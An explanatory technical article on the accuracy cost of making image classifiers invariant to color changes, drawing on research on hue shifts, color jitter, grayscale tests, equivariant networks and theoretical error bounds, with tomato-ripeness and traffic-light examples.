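# The accuracy cost of color invariance when color carries class information

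## What is a color-invariant classifier?

A color-invariant classifier is an image classifier whose output stays the same when an image's colors change in a specified way. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixels and outputs a class, such as "bus" or "goldfinch". Engineers train classifiers to be color-invariant because the colors in a photograph depend on the lighting, the weather and the camera as well as on the object. This training helps when color varies for those reasons, but it can reduce accuracy when the classes differ partly in color.

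Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of tomatoes into ripe and unripe. A tomato can look greener in a photograph because the lamp over it is greenish or because the tomato is unripe. Changing the lamp doesn't change the correct label, so the lamp causes nuisance color variation, which carries no information about the class. Replacing a ripe tomato with an unripe one produces a color signal, meaning color variation that helps to tell the classes apart. The classifier receives only the pixels, and both causes can produce the same ones.

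### How a pixel gets its color

Three things fix the color of a pixel. The illuminant is the light that falls on the scene, and it has a color of its own that tints the image. The reflectance of a surface is the share of light that it returns at each wavelength, which is what people usually mean by an object's own color. The camera then weighs the returned light through its red, green and blue sensors. For a matte surface, *Multi-color balance for color constancy* (2021) gives the standard equation:

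P(c) = ∫ E(λ) S(λ) R(c, λ) dλ, for c = red, green, blue

Here E is the strength of the illuminant at wavelength λ, S is the reflectance, R is the sensitivity of the camera's channel c, and the integral runs over the visible spectrum. A new lamp changes E and a different fruit changes S. The pixel value depends on E and S only through their product, so we can't tell from that value alone which of them changed.

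A common approximation makes this easy to see in numbers. It treats each channel of the pixel as the object's own color in that channel times the light's color in that channel. Suppose the tomato reads (200, 60, 40) in red, green and blue under neutral light, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A lamp that is weak in red and strong in green, with factors (0.4, 1.2, 0.8), turns this into (80, 72, 32), a dark olive. A half-ripe fruit whose own color is (80, 72, 32) gives the same pixel under neutral light. Recovering the illuminant from the pixel is therefore what *Color Constancy by Reweighting Image Feature Maps* (2018) calls an ill-posed problem: more than one answer fits the data. (The approximation applies to raw sensor values, and these numbers ignore the processing that a camera does afterwards.)

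Real tomatoes are also shiny. *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025) adds a second term to the equation to account for light that bounces straight off the surface. This term depends on the illuminant and the camera but not on the surface's reflectance, so the glint on a tomato has the color of the lamp and gives a clue about the light that a single matte pixel lacks. People are good at discounting the light, so a tomato looks red at both noon and dusk. How well software can do this depends on models of natural lighting.

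### Hue, saturation and brightness

Most color training works with hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue. Hue is the kind of color, given as an angle on the color wheel: red at 0°, green at 120°, blue at 240°, and back to red at 360°. Saturation is the strength of the color, from gray at 0 to fully vivid at 1. The HSV color model pairs these with a brightness that it calls value. The documentation page OpenCV's *Color conversions*, from a widely used image-processing library, gives the formulas. With the channels scaled to run from 0 to 1, they are:

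- V = the largest of R, G and B
- S = (V − the smallest of R, G and B) / V
- H = 60 × (G − B) / (V − the smallest), when red is the largest channel

When green is the largest channel, hue is 120 + 60 × (B − R) / (largest channel − smallest channel). When blue is the largest, a similar formula starts from 240. For the tomato pixel (200, 60, 40), value is 200/255, or 0.78, and saturation is (200 − 40)/200 = 0.80. Hue is 60 × 20/160 = 7.5°, a slightly orange red.

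To shift the hue, a program adds an angle to H, leaves S and V unchanged, and converts back. Adding 90° moves the tomato to 97.5°, a yellowish green, and the pixel becomes (100, 200, 40). The table compares this shift with the effect of the greenish lamp and also includes a light gray plate under the tomato.

| Pixel | R, G, B | Hue | Saturation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato, neutral light | 200, 60, 40 | 7.5° | 0.80 | 0.78 |
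| Tomato after a 90° hue shift | 100, 200, 40 | 97.5° | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Tomato under the greenish lamp | 80, 72, 32 | 50° | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Plate, neutral light | 200, 200, 200 | none | 0 | 0.78 |
| Plate after a 90° hue shift | 200, 200, 200 | none | 0 | 0.78 |
| Plate under the greenish lamp | 80, 240, 160 | 150° | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The lamp tints the gray plate, but the hue shift leaves it unchanged because gray has no hue to rotate. Hue shifts therefore imitate lighting changes poorly, although engineers often use them to prepare classifiers for such changes. HSV also matches human vision only loosely. The shift left the tomato pixel's value at 0.78, yet the green version looks clearly lighter. OpenCV's grayscale formula, which weights green most heavily, gives the pixel a brightness of about 100 before the shift and about 152 after it.

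### Invariance, robustness and equivariance

Let x be an image, f(x) the classifier's output for it, t a color change, and t(x) the image after that change. The color bound, B, is the set of changes that the training or the test may use, for instance all hue shifts of up to 10° in either direction. Color invariance means:

f(t(x)) = f(x), for every image x and every t in B

Nothing in this formula requires the output to be correct. A program that answers "ripe" to every picture satisfies it perfectly. Robustness within a bound does bring in the right answer. For an image x whose true class is y, it means:

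class of f(t(x)) = y, for every t in B

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when the worst permitted change is applied to each image. Robust accuracy can be much lower. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) tested a network that correctly classified 93.6% of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. For each image, they tried up to 1,000 random shifts of hue and saturation, applying the same shift to every pixel, and stopped when the network made a mistake. Accuracy fell to 5.7%. A random search can miss the worst change, so the true robust accuracy may have been even lower.

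The tomato example shows that strict invariance is a stronger requirement than robustness. With a bound of 10°, a robust classifier must label the red fruit "ripe" at every hue from −2.5° to 17.5°, and a green fruit at 97.5° "unripe" at every hue from 87.5° to 107.5°. It can do both by placing the boundary between the classes at 50°, for example. Strict invariance rules out any such boundary. If no 10° shift may change the output for any image, then nine such shifts in a row cannot change it either, and nine shifts turn the red tomato into the green one. In practice, people call a network color-invariant when its output hardly changes on the images they test, which is a weaker property.

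Color equivariance is a property of the features inside a network, the intermediate numbers that it computes on the way from pixels to class. If Φ(x) stands for those features, equivariance means:

Φ(t(x)) = t′(Φ(x)), for every image x and every t in B

Here t′ is a known rearrangement of the features that corresponds to the color change t. The features change predictably with the color, so they retain information about it. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) builds this property into a network for hue. The network's first layer holds several copies of each learned filter, a small pattern detector, that differ only by a rotation of hue. If there are three copies, they are 120° apart. A 120° shift turns the tomato pixel (200, 60, 40) into (40, 200, 60), the same three numbers in different channels. If one copy of a filter responds to the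 edge of the red tomato, the next copy responds just as strongly to the edge of the green one. The network can therefore use what it has learned about round red shapes to recognize round green ones, and which copy responds still distinguishes the two fruits.

Invariance is the special case in which t′ leaves the features unchanged. Lengyel and colleagues also made an invariant version of their network by keeping only the largest response across the copies and discarding the record of which copy it came from. A red tomato and the green version produced by a 120° hue rotation then give the same features. In *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) extend equivariance from hue to saturation and luminance. Like Lengyel's group, they object that invariant networks discard information that is useful for telling similar classes apart.

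### Two ways to train for it

A network can be invariant by construction, as with the largest-response step. More often, engineers train an ordinary network on altered images. Training adjusts the network to lower a loss, L, a number that grows as the output departs from the label y. Color jitter alters the hue, saturation, brightness and contrast of each training image at random and lowers the average loss:

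minimize the average over (x, y) of [ the average over random t in B of L(f(t(x)), y) ]

The software's settings define the color bound. In *ColorJitter*, from the popular neural network library PyTorch, a brightness setting of 0.4 multiplies brightness by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4. For hue, *transform color jitter* (2025), the documentation for the R version of the tool, describes a uniform draw between −h and h, with h at most 0.5. PyTorch's *adjust_hue* shows that the unit is a full turn of the color wheel. A setting of 0.1 therefore allows a shift of up to 36° either way, which can make the tomato any hue from pinkish red to orange, and a setting of 0.5 allows every hue.

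Adversarial color training replaces the random change with the most damaging one:

minimize the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over t in B of L(f(t(x)), y) ]

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula with a separate interval for each kind of change, including hue and saturation. To find the maximum, the program starts from a random value in the interval and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It pulls the value back if it has left the interval, and repeats this seven times per kind of change during training. The network then learns from the resulting image. Training with jitter can leave a high loss at a few rare colors as long as the average is low, but the adversarial formula counts only the worst color for each image, so the outer edge of the bound matters far more.

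Both formulas keep the label y unchanged when the color changes. Hosseini and Poovendran defend this by citing the shape bias of human vision. People name objects by shape more than by color, so a recolored object should keep its name. This is reasonable for the CIFAR-10 classes, since a blue truck is still a truck.

### Why engineers want color invariance

No training set contains every object in every light through every camera, and some colors are rarer in it than others. Lengyel and colleagues give the example of a network that saw mostly red cars in training and may fail on the same car in blue. Their measurements on Stanford Cars, where the task is to name a car's model from a photograph, support this. A standard network reached 76.5% on the unaltered test images, but averaged only 55.6% when they shifted the hue of those images by various amounts around the whole color wheel. The same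 network trained with color jitter scored 80.6% on the unaltered images and 80.7% on the shifted ones. A car's paint reveals almost nothing about its model, and here color jitter raised accuracy on the unaltered images by about four points.

Training on recolored images also helps against a deliberate search. Hosseini and Poovendran trained a network of the same design on both original and randomly color-shifted images. Its accuracy under their search was 69.1%, compared with 5.7% without such training. Its clean accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 93.6% for the first network. However, they had taken the first network ready-made, so other differences in training may account for part of the gap.

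The assumption that a color change leaves the label correct fails for tomato ripeness. With a hue setting of 0.5, color jitter will sooner or later turn a ripe tomato's (200, 60, 40) into (100, 200, 40) and keep the label "ripe", although a person would now call the fruit unripe. This shift is a label-changing perturbation. Another training image shows an unripe tomato with the same pixel value, (100, 200, 40), and the label "unripe". In a wide shot, a classifier might still detect the recoloring, because the same shift turns green leaves blue. But in a close crop that shows only evenly colored skin, the two pictures are identical and have contradictory labels, so no classifier can get both right. A classifier can therefore lose accuracy when the permitted color changes overlap with the color differences between its classes.

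## When does color tell classes apart?

To find out whether color helps to separate the classes of a task, we can compare the best accuracy that a classifier could reach on the color images with the best it could reach on gray copies of them. The gap between the two is what color adds to the task. Its size depends on what else in the picture gives the class away:

- **Color is the only cue.** Ripe and unripe tomatoes can have the same size and shape. A classifier that ignores color then does little better than guessing.
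- **Color duplicates another cue.** A traffic light shows its state by the color of the lit lamp and also by the lamp's position. A classifier that ignores color can still read the state while the housing is visible.
- **Color adds to other cues.** Bird species differ in shape, markings and color. A classifier that ignores color gets many of them right but mixes up species that differ mainly in color.

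Nobody can measure the best possible accuracy directly, so researchers estimate it from trained networks. These estimates can be misleading, because a network may rely heavily on color even when it could have learned to solve the task by shape.

### Ripe and unripe fruit

Fruit grading comes closest to the case in which color is the only cue. *Fruit Ripeness Classification* (2022), a survey of automatic grading, attributes a strawberry's ripeness level to its surface color and describes a simple convolutional network (one that scans an image with learned filters) that graded strawberries with up to 91.6% accuracy. Some older methods used very little besides color. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Palm Fruit Maturity Classification* (2025) mentions one that judged maturity from the mean and range of the red, green and blue values. These statistics contain no information about the fruit's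 outline, so the method's correct grades must come from color and brightness.

These results show that color is useful for grading, but not how much accuracy would remain without it. The strawberry network also picked up size and shape, and ripe fruit may differ from unripe fruit in both. To learn how much of the 91.6% came from color, someone would have to train the same network on gray copies of the same photographs. A small dataset would give only a rough answer, and one early study of palm fruit had just 120 photographs, 30 for each of four ripeness levels.

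A gray copy removes hue and saturation but keeps brightness, which also differs between the red and green tomato pixels, with gray levels of about 100 and 152. On a packing line with fixed lamps, a gray camera could tell these two apart. It could not do so reliably in photographs from many places, because a green tomato under a lamp a third dimmer has almost the same gray level as a red one under the original lamp.

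Whether ripeness color carries class information depends on the classes. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, examined GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, including "strawberry". Of the feature detectors at a middle layer, the most important for this class responded to red objects, the next two to dots and bumps, and a fourth to roughly triangular natural objects. Unripe strawberries did not activate the red detector, and the network often misclassified them. The difference between a green strawberry and a red one is the signal when the task is to grade ripeness, but it is nuisance variation when the task is only to name the fruit, and GoogLeNet had not learned to ignore it.

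### Traffic lights

A common traffic light has three bulbs, one for each state (*Self-Driving Cars*, 2019), so software can read the state without color. *Detection and Classification of Industrial Signal Lights for Factory Floors* (2020) describes a method that finds bright areas, keeps those with the shape and proportions of a lens, and reads the state from their position in the housing, with red at the top, yellow in the middle and green at the bottom.

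Software can also read a traffic light's state from color alone. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of driving scenes, labels its traffic lights with a fixed color rule instead of a trained network. The rule takes the bright pixels inside each light's outline and checks their hue, saturation and value against set ranges. It accepts hues from 320° through 0° to 50° as red, from 40° to 100° as yellow, and from 100° to 190° as green. A color counts as present only if at least 10 pixels, and at least 0.5% of the valid ones, fall within its range. On 11,318 hand-labeled lights, the rule matched the human label 97.81% of the time. Most of the errors involved yellow, whose hue range overlaps red's.

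Neither result measures what color adds when position is already available. The color rule did not use position, and it worked on lights whose outlines were already known. Together, though, the two methods show that either cue can identify a light's state, so color is redundant in an ordinary daytime view.

Position can't substitute for a traffic light's color when the position is unreadable. At night a black housing can disappear against the sky, leaving only a glowing disc. A tight crop around the lit lamp doesn't show whether it is at the top or bottom, and a housing mounted on its side needs a different rule for position. In such images color may be the only cue left. A classifier trained to ignore hue could score well on ordinary test images, where it can use position, and fail on these. If the test set contained few of them, the average accuracy would barely reflect the failures.

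The hues that distinguish classes can vary between types of object. *Audio-Visual Traffic Light State Detection for Urban Robots* (2024) measured the hues of pedestrian lights and found about 150° to 200° for green and 340° to 360° for red, which leaves a wide gap between the two. These ranges differed from those of vehicle lights, a difference the study tentatively attributes to coloration, regional design and manufacturing.

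### Testing a trained network on gray images

The simplest test of a network's dependence on color is to give it gray copies of the test images and count the additional errors. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) ran this test on a network trained on color photographs. The network's first guess was wrong for 27.50% of the color images and 51.12% of the gray copies. The correct class was missing from its top five guesses for 10.14% of the color images and 26.37% of the gray copies.

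Averages like these hide large differences between classes. Alsallakh and colleagues ran GoogLeNet on gray copies of the validation images of ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and measured the change in precision for groups of related classes. Precision here is the share of images assigned to a group that really belong to it. It fell by 60 points for fruits, 43 for vegetables and 67 for dishes, but by only 3 points each for wheeled vehicles and structures, and it did not change for seats or electronic equipment. The training images of most manufactured objects varied widely in color, so the network had to use other features to recognize them.

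Some manufactured objects were exceptions to this pattern. The figure fell by 84 points for lifeboats, 58 for tennis balls, 48 for jack-o'-lanterns and 42 for lipsticks. A person can easily recognize a lifeboat in a black-and-white photograph, but Alsallakh and colleagues found that the network had come to depend on the particular color each of these classes had in the training images, even where the objects had distinctive shapes.

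A drop in accuracy on gray images measures how much a particular network relies on color, rather than how much color adds to the task. In the lifeboat example, the network had no chance to learn what lifeboats look like without color. Alsallakh and colleagues suggested adding gray copies to the training data to reduce this reliance, but noted that color remains necessary for classes such as green snakes, which are otherwise hard to tell from similar classes.

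### Training a second network without color

We can estimate how much color adds to accuracy by comparing the color network with a second network trained and tested on gray images. Both should have the same design, photographs and training schedule. Training on gray images lets the second network learn to rely on shape, texture and brightness, so the difference in accuracy between the two approximates color's contribution. The estimate holds for one design and one dataset, and a better gray network would lower it.

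Kihara, Yasuki and Taki ran an experiment close to this in *The Shape of Events* (September 2026). They trained a set of ResNet-34 networks on ImageNet, several of them by distillation, in which a student network learns to match the class probabilities that a teacher network outputs. In one pair, both students learned from the correct labels on color images and from a teacher. One student's teacher was trained on color images and the other's on gray images, and the second student saw gray copies of the images when learning from its teacher.

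On unaltered color images the two students were almost equal, at 74.7% for the one with the color teacher and 74.6% for the one with the gray teacher. On gray images they scored 63.0% and 69.5%. The student with the color teacher lost almost 12 points and the other about 5, so more than half of the larger drop came from a lack of training with gray images. About 5 points is therefore a better estimate of how much color adds to this design's accuracy on ImageNet. Even that may be too high, since a network trained only on gray images might do better still. It is also an average over 1,000 classes, and the effect on any one class may be quite different.

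### Rotating the hue

Converting an image to gray removes its color information, while rotating its hue makes that information wrong. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) tested hue changes on a small scale with AlexNet, an early and influential ImageNet network. They changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make the apple green and then blue, and concluded that color can be very important for classification. They also trained a second network to reconstruct the picture from AlexNet's output. It could recover the apple's color from the predicted class probabilities alone, so the color information had survived to the last layer.

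Kihara and colleagues made the test systematic by rotating the hue of every ImageNet validation image in steps of 36° around the color wheel and comparing nine networks. The nine included the two students already described, a network with ordinary training, and a student whose teacher saw only black-and-white images with no gray levels. Two more students learned from an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness but not color. One used both its teacher's answers and the correct labels, and the other used only the teacher's answers.

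The remaining three networks trained on altered images. One trained on images with random noise, and another on images with adversarial noise, which is small changes to individual pixels chosen to raise the loss. The third trained on a mix of ordinary images and "stylized" ones, in which a style-transfer program had replaced the original textures. The table gives accuracy in percent. The hue column averages ten angles, including the unrotated images, and Kihara and colleagues plot the results for three of the networks only as curves.

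| Training | Unaltered | Gray | Hue average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Color teacher | 74.7 | 63.0 | curve only |
| Gray teacher | 74.6 | 69.5 | curve only |
| Black-and-white teacher | 64.8 | 56.2 | curve only |
| Event teacher and labels | 69.7 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Event teacher alone | 53.5 | 52.6 | 52.4 |
| Random noise | 74.4 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| Adversarial noise | 66.0 | 49.5 | 50.6 |
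| Stylized images | 72.2 | 62.5 | 62.3 |

The ordinary network averaged about 60.5% on rotated images across the nine angles, slightly below its 62.4% on gray images, so wrong colors hurt it somewhat more than missing ones. The students with gray and black-and-white teachers varied less in accuracy from angle to angle than the ordinary network did, while the student with the color teacher did about as well as the ordinary network.

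Hosseini and Poovendran justified keeping the label when the color changes by arguing that people name objects by shape. In Kihara and colleagues' tests, however, networks with a stronger preference for shape were no less sensitive to hue changes. They measured this preference with pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Among the answers that matched either cue, the ordinary network chose the shape 21% of the time and the network trained on stylized images 43%, but their averages under hue rotation were almost the same. The network trained on adversarial noise chose the shape most often, at 57%, and lost the most accuracy when the hue changed. Kihara and colleagues suggest that this training suppresses fine texture and may make a network rely more on the color cues that remain.

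The student that learned from the event teacher alone came close to true color invariance, since its accuracy hardly changed between the three columns. But its accuracy was so low that it still did worse on rotated images than the ordinary network. Adding the labels produced a more useful student, with a higher hue average than the ordinary network and a clean accuracy 4.2 points lower. That 4.2-point loss shouldn't be attributed to ignoring color, because the event teacher was only 48.4% accurate on its own recordings, and the student with the gray teacher gained resistance to color changes without losing any clean accuracy. With a longer and stronger training recipe, the event student's advantage on rotated images shrank from 3.6 points to 1.8.

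### Counting color-selective neurons

Accuracy tests treat the network as a sealed box. The color selectivity index looks inside it, at single neurons. For a given neuron, researchers collect the N image patches that activate it most, make gray copies of them, and compare its responses. Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Planckian Jitter*, give the formula:

α = 1 − (sum of the neuron's responses to the N gray patches) / (sum of its responses to the same N patches in color)

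If a neuron's responses add up to 80 on the color patches and 20 on the gray ones, α is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. If the gray total is 76 instead, α is 0.05. Zini and colleagues count a neuron as highly color-selective if α is above 0.25 and as practically colorblind if it is below 0.1, using thresholds based on earlier work.

Using the index, *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* found that 30% of the neurons in the second convolutional layer were color-selective, as were around 20% in deeper layers. Zini and colleagues used the index to study the effect of training, comparing networks that had learned to give matching features to differently altered copies of the same image. With the usual color jitter, which in their setup included random conversion to gray, the last layer had far fewer color-sensitive neurons than with milder color changes. Removing the conversion to gray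 restored many of them.

Counting a network's color-tuned neurons does not measure how many of its answers would change without color. For example, a traffic-light network might have many neurons tuned to red and green and still classify every daytime image correctly from the position of the lit lamp.

### Birds, flowers, dogs and cars

The most direct evidence on classes that differ in shape, texture and color together comes from a network that processes color separately. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) uses a classifier with two branches. One branch receives a gray copy of the image and learns shapes and textures. The other receives a color copy shrunk to a grid of 28 by 28 cells and processes each cell independently, so it can detect that a patch is yellow but not that it is shaped like a wing.

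Each branch scores every location from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles one part of one class, such as the head of one bird species. The network multiplies the two scores, keeps the highest product in the image for each part, and averages over the parts to get the score for the class. If a bird's head scores 0.9 for a species on shape and texture but only 0.2 on color, the product is 0.18, so the wrong color nearly rules that head out. During training, a separate loss trains the gray branch to classify by itself. Pach and colleagues could therefore compare the accuracy of the gray branch with that of the whole network on four datasets with closely related classes.

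| Dataset | Gray branch | Both branches | Gain from color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 species | 80.4% | 81.8% | 1.4 points |
| Flowers, 102 kinds | 93.6% | 95.3% | 1.7 points |
| Dogs, 120 breeds | 78.6% | 78.9% | 0.3 points |
| Cars, 196 models | 91.7% | 91.7% | none |

Color removed about a quarter of the gray branch's errors on flowers, compared with about 7% on birds. The accuracy gain on flowers looks smaller than it is because the gray branch made few errors there. The gain on dogs is too small to count as an effect, since the full network's accuracy varied by about 0.4 points between training runs. By this measure, color added nothing on cars, as one would expect of objects that are manufactured in many colors. Yet the standard network that Lengyel and colleagues tested on the same car dataset relied heavily on color, losing about 21 points on average when they shifted the hue.

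The figures for birds and flowers may understate what color can contribute, because the color branch receives only a coarse grid and would miss a thin eye-ring or a small wing patch. Pach and colleagues also tested PIP-Net, a related network that receives ordinary color images in a single branch. It reached 84.3% on birds, compared with 81.5% for the two-branch network in the same comparison. On flowers, however, PIP-Net reached only 91.8%, less than the gray branch. Differences in design can thus matter as much as color, so comparisons within one network are more trustworthy than comparisons between two. Even within the two-branch network, the effect of color is not fully isolated, because the branches trained together and a gray network trained alone might score differently.

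Pach and colleagues then tested the bird classifiers on images with randomly rotated hues. They added a correction that scales each pixel's red, green and blue values to restore its original gray level. For the tomato pixel that a 90° rotation turned green, the correction multiplies (100, 200, 40) by 0.66, which gives (66, 131, 26), a darker green. With this correction, any loss of accuracy comes from changes in hue and saturation, not brightness.

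| Network | Original birds | Hue-rotated birds |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| Both branches | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| Gray branch | 80.3% | 80.3% |

The gray branch scored the same on both sets because its input did not change. The whole two-branch network lost about 10 points and ended up well below the gray branch alone. Adding color had raised accuracy by less than 2 points when the color was right and lowered it by more than 8 when it was wrong. PIP-Net lost almost 31 points.

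Part of that loss comes from the test rather than from a fault in the networks. Some bird species differ mainly in color, and a large enough hue rotation can give one species the colors of another. A birdwatcher who saw only the altered photograph might also name the second species, but the test would count that answer as an error. Rotation creates no such doubt about the correct label for a car, so the same change can be a fair test of robustness for some classes even though it changes the correct label for others.

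## How much accuracy must color invariance cost?

The unavoidable loss of accuracy from color invariance is the difference in accuracy between the best possible classifier and the best classifier that ignores the stated color changes. Trained networks are usually less accurate than both because training data, computing time and network size are limited. Better engineering cannot remove this difference, and we can calculate it for simple tasks.

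### The limit for a fully invariant classifier

Start with one image and collect every image that the permitted color changes can turn it into. Call this collection a recoloring set. Under hue shifts, a close crop of ripe tomato skin shares its set with the same crop in green, blue and every other hue. A fully invariant classifier gives one answer for the whole set. If the set contains images of several classes, that answer can be right for only one of them, so the best choice is the commonest class in the set. Averaging over the sets gives the highest accuracy that an invariant classifier can reach:

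best invariant accuracy = sum over sets O of [ P(O) × the largest P(y | O) over all classes y ]

Here P(O) is the probability that a test image belongs to set O, and P(y | O) is the share of class y among the test images in that set. An unrestricted classifier can choose the likeliest class for each image separately:

best accuracy = average over images x of [ the largest P(y | x) over all classes y ]

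The unavoidable cost is the second quantity minus the first. It can't be negative, because an unrestricted classifier can still give a whole set the same answer whenever that is best.

Suppose that 70% of the close crops show ripe fruit and 30% show unripe fruit, that color always distinguishes the two, and that the crops otherwise look alike. All of them then fall into one recoloring set. The best hue-invariant classifier labels every crop "ripe" and is right for 70% of them. A classifier that uses color is right for all of them, so invariance lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points.

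Suppose that half the crops of each kind also show a grade printed in black. Hue shifts leave black unchanged, so a crop marked "ripe" never shares a set with one marked "unripe". The invariant classifier can read the grade where it is printed and answer "ripe" elsewhere, for an accuracy of 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70% = 85%. The printed grade halves the accuracy loss from 30 points to 15.

Narrowing the color bound doesn't reduce the accuracy lost to strict invariance. Small shifts add up, so strict invariance to shifts of up to 10° produces the same recoloring sets as invariance to every hue shift.

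Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove this limit for a broad family of image changes that includes rotations and mirror flips. They assume that each image's class is certain, so a classifier that need not be invariant could reach 100% accuracy. They define a set's total dissent as the combined probability of all its images outside its most common class. An invariant classifier's error is at least the sum of the total dissent over all sets. A sufficiently flexible invariant classifier can reach this limit by assigning every image in a set that set's most common class.

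### Which images share a set

Everything in this calculation depends on which recolored images really occur. Wang and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **Correct:** the changed image occurs in the data and has the same class, as when a red car becomes a blue car of the same model.
- **Incorrect:** the changed image occurs and has a different class, as with the close crops of tomato skin.
- **Extrinsic:** the changed image never occurs in the data at all.

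Only the incorrect case adds to the limit. The wide shot of a ripe tomato is an extrinsic case, because shifting its hue until the fruit looks unripe turns the leaves blue, and no photograph of an unripe tomato has blue leaves. The ripe and unripe wide shots therefore belong to different sets, and a hue-invariant classifier could tell them apart by comparing the fruit with the leaves. If the leaves have a hue of 120°, the ripe fruit at 7.5° differs from them by 112.5° and the unripe fruit at 97.5° by only 22.5°. Shifting the hue of the whole picture leaves both differences unchanged, but converting it to gray would remove them.

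Wang and colleagues tested the limit on printed digits, using a network that was invariant to quarter turns and mirror flips. A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so the network should get half of the 6s and 9s wrong. These two digits make up a fifth of the images, which puts the calculated ceiling at 90%. The network reached 92.5%, compared with 96.62% for an ordinary network. Wang and colleagues suggest that it beat the ceiling because a turned 9 isn't quite a 6 in some fonts. Similarly, a goldfinch with rotated hues may resemble another species without matching it exactly, and a flexible invariant network can use the remaining difference.

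The limit is hard to calculate for photographs. Hardly any two pictures in a collection are exact recolorings of each other, so counting the classes in each set of recolorings would give a cost of zero for almost any dataset. The calculation also needs an estimate of how often overlapping images would occur among all possible test images. Wang and colleagues call this need for outside knowledge the main limitation of their theory.

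### Ten digits in three colors

Artificial images avoid this difficulty because researchers can decide how color relates to class. Lengyel and colleagues, who built the color-equivariant network, made such a test from MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They colored the digits red, green or blue on a gray background, and a network had to identify both the digit and its color, which makes 30 classes. The training set had only 1,514 images and was "long-tailed", meaning that a few classes had many examples and most had few. The test set had 250 images of each class.

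A classifier that ignores color can identify the digit but must guess among three equally common colors, so its accuracy on this test set can't exceed one third, even if it identifies every digit correctly. Lengyel and colleagues trained four networks with about the same number of parameters and averaged each result over ten runs.

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network on gray images | 24.19% |
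| Invariant version of the equivariant network | 29.43% |
| *Ceiling without color* | *33.3%* |
| Ordinary network on color images | 71.59% |
| Color-equivariant network | 91.35% |

Both invariant networks scored below the ceiling. The ceiling applies to the gray network only if red, green and blue are equally bright once converted to gray, and the network's score gives no evidence that it used a difference in brightness.

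If an invariant network picks the right color one time in three, we can multiply its accuracy by three to estimate how often it classified the digit correctly. This gives about 73% for the gray network and 88% for the invariant version of the equivariant network. The corresponding networks with color had close to the same scores, 71.59% and 91.35%, but theirs required the correct color as well as the correct digit. The invariant networks therefore seem to have classified digits about as well as their counterparts, and lost accuracy almost entirely because they could not distinguish the colors.

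Lengyel and colleagues found that giving rare classes more weight in the loss made no significant difference, so the imbalance in the training set doesn't explain the invariant networks' low scores. Training with color jitter had a large effect, leaving the ordinary and equivariant networks no better than the invariant version, although their designs allowed them to use color. Jitter had made the color labels contradictory, as it does with close crops of tomatoes.

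The unavoidable drop in accuracy also depends on how common each class is in the test set. Suppose that 80% of the 3s were red, 15% green and 5% blue. A color-blind classifier could label every 3 "red 3" and be right 80% of the time, so the drop for that digit would be 20 points, instead of 67 if the colors were equally common. An average over an unbalanced test set can therefore make the drop look small even when the classifier gets every example in the rarer colors wrong.

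### Robustness within a color bound

Robustness to hue shifts within a bound can reduce accuracy much less than strict invariance does. For example, a ripe tomato at a hue of 7.5° and an unripe one at 97.5° might look the same in every other way. An adversary that can shift the hue by up to 40° can move the first up to 47.5° and the second down to 57.5°, so a classifier can still tell them apart. With a bound of 45°, the adversary can turn both into the same image at 52.5°, and no classifier can label both correctly. This conflict begins when the bound reaches half the hue distance between the two images.

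*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) turns this observation into a general lower limit on error for tasks with two classes. The paper pairs images from opposite classes when the adversary can make them identical. A classifier can be robustly right about at most one image in each pair, so the largest possible number of pairs that share no images determines the lowest possible error.

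Real classes have a spread of colors, and some pairs come into conflict well before others. The numbers in the following example are invented to make the calculation easy. Suppose each image has a color score and a shape score. Ripe tomatoes average +2 in color and +1 in shape, and unripe ones average −2 and −1. The classes are equally common. Within each class, the two scores are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary can move the color score by up to ε in either direction but can't change the shape score.

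Consider a classifier that answers "ripe" when a × color + b × shape is above zero. For ripe tomatoes, this total averages 2a + b and has a standard deviation of √(a² + b²). If Φ(t) stands for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t, then:

clean accuracy = Φ( (2a + b) / √(a² + b²) )

By symmetry, the formula also holds for the unripe class. Accuracy is highest when the weights (a, b) are proportional to the averages, (2, 1), and is then Φ(√5), or 98.7%.

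The adversary does the most damage to a ripe tomato by lowering its color score by ε, and to an unripe one by raising it by ε. As long as a is not negative, this changes the 2 in the formula to 2 − ε:

robust accuracy = Φ( (a(2 − ε) + b) / √(a² + b²) )

For ε up to 2, the best weights are now (2 − ε, 1). Substituting them into the two formulas gives:

- clean accuracy = Φ( (2(2 − ε) + 1) / √((2 − ε)² + 1) )
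- robust accuracy = Φ( √((2 − ε)² + 1) )

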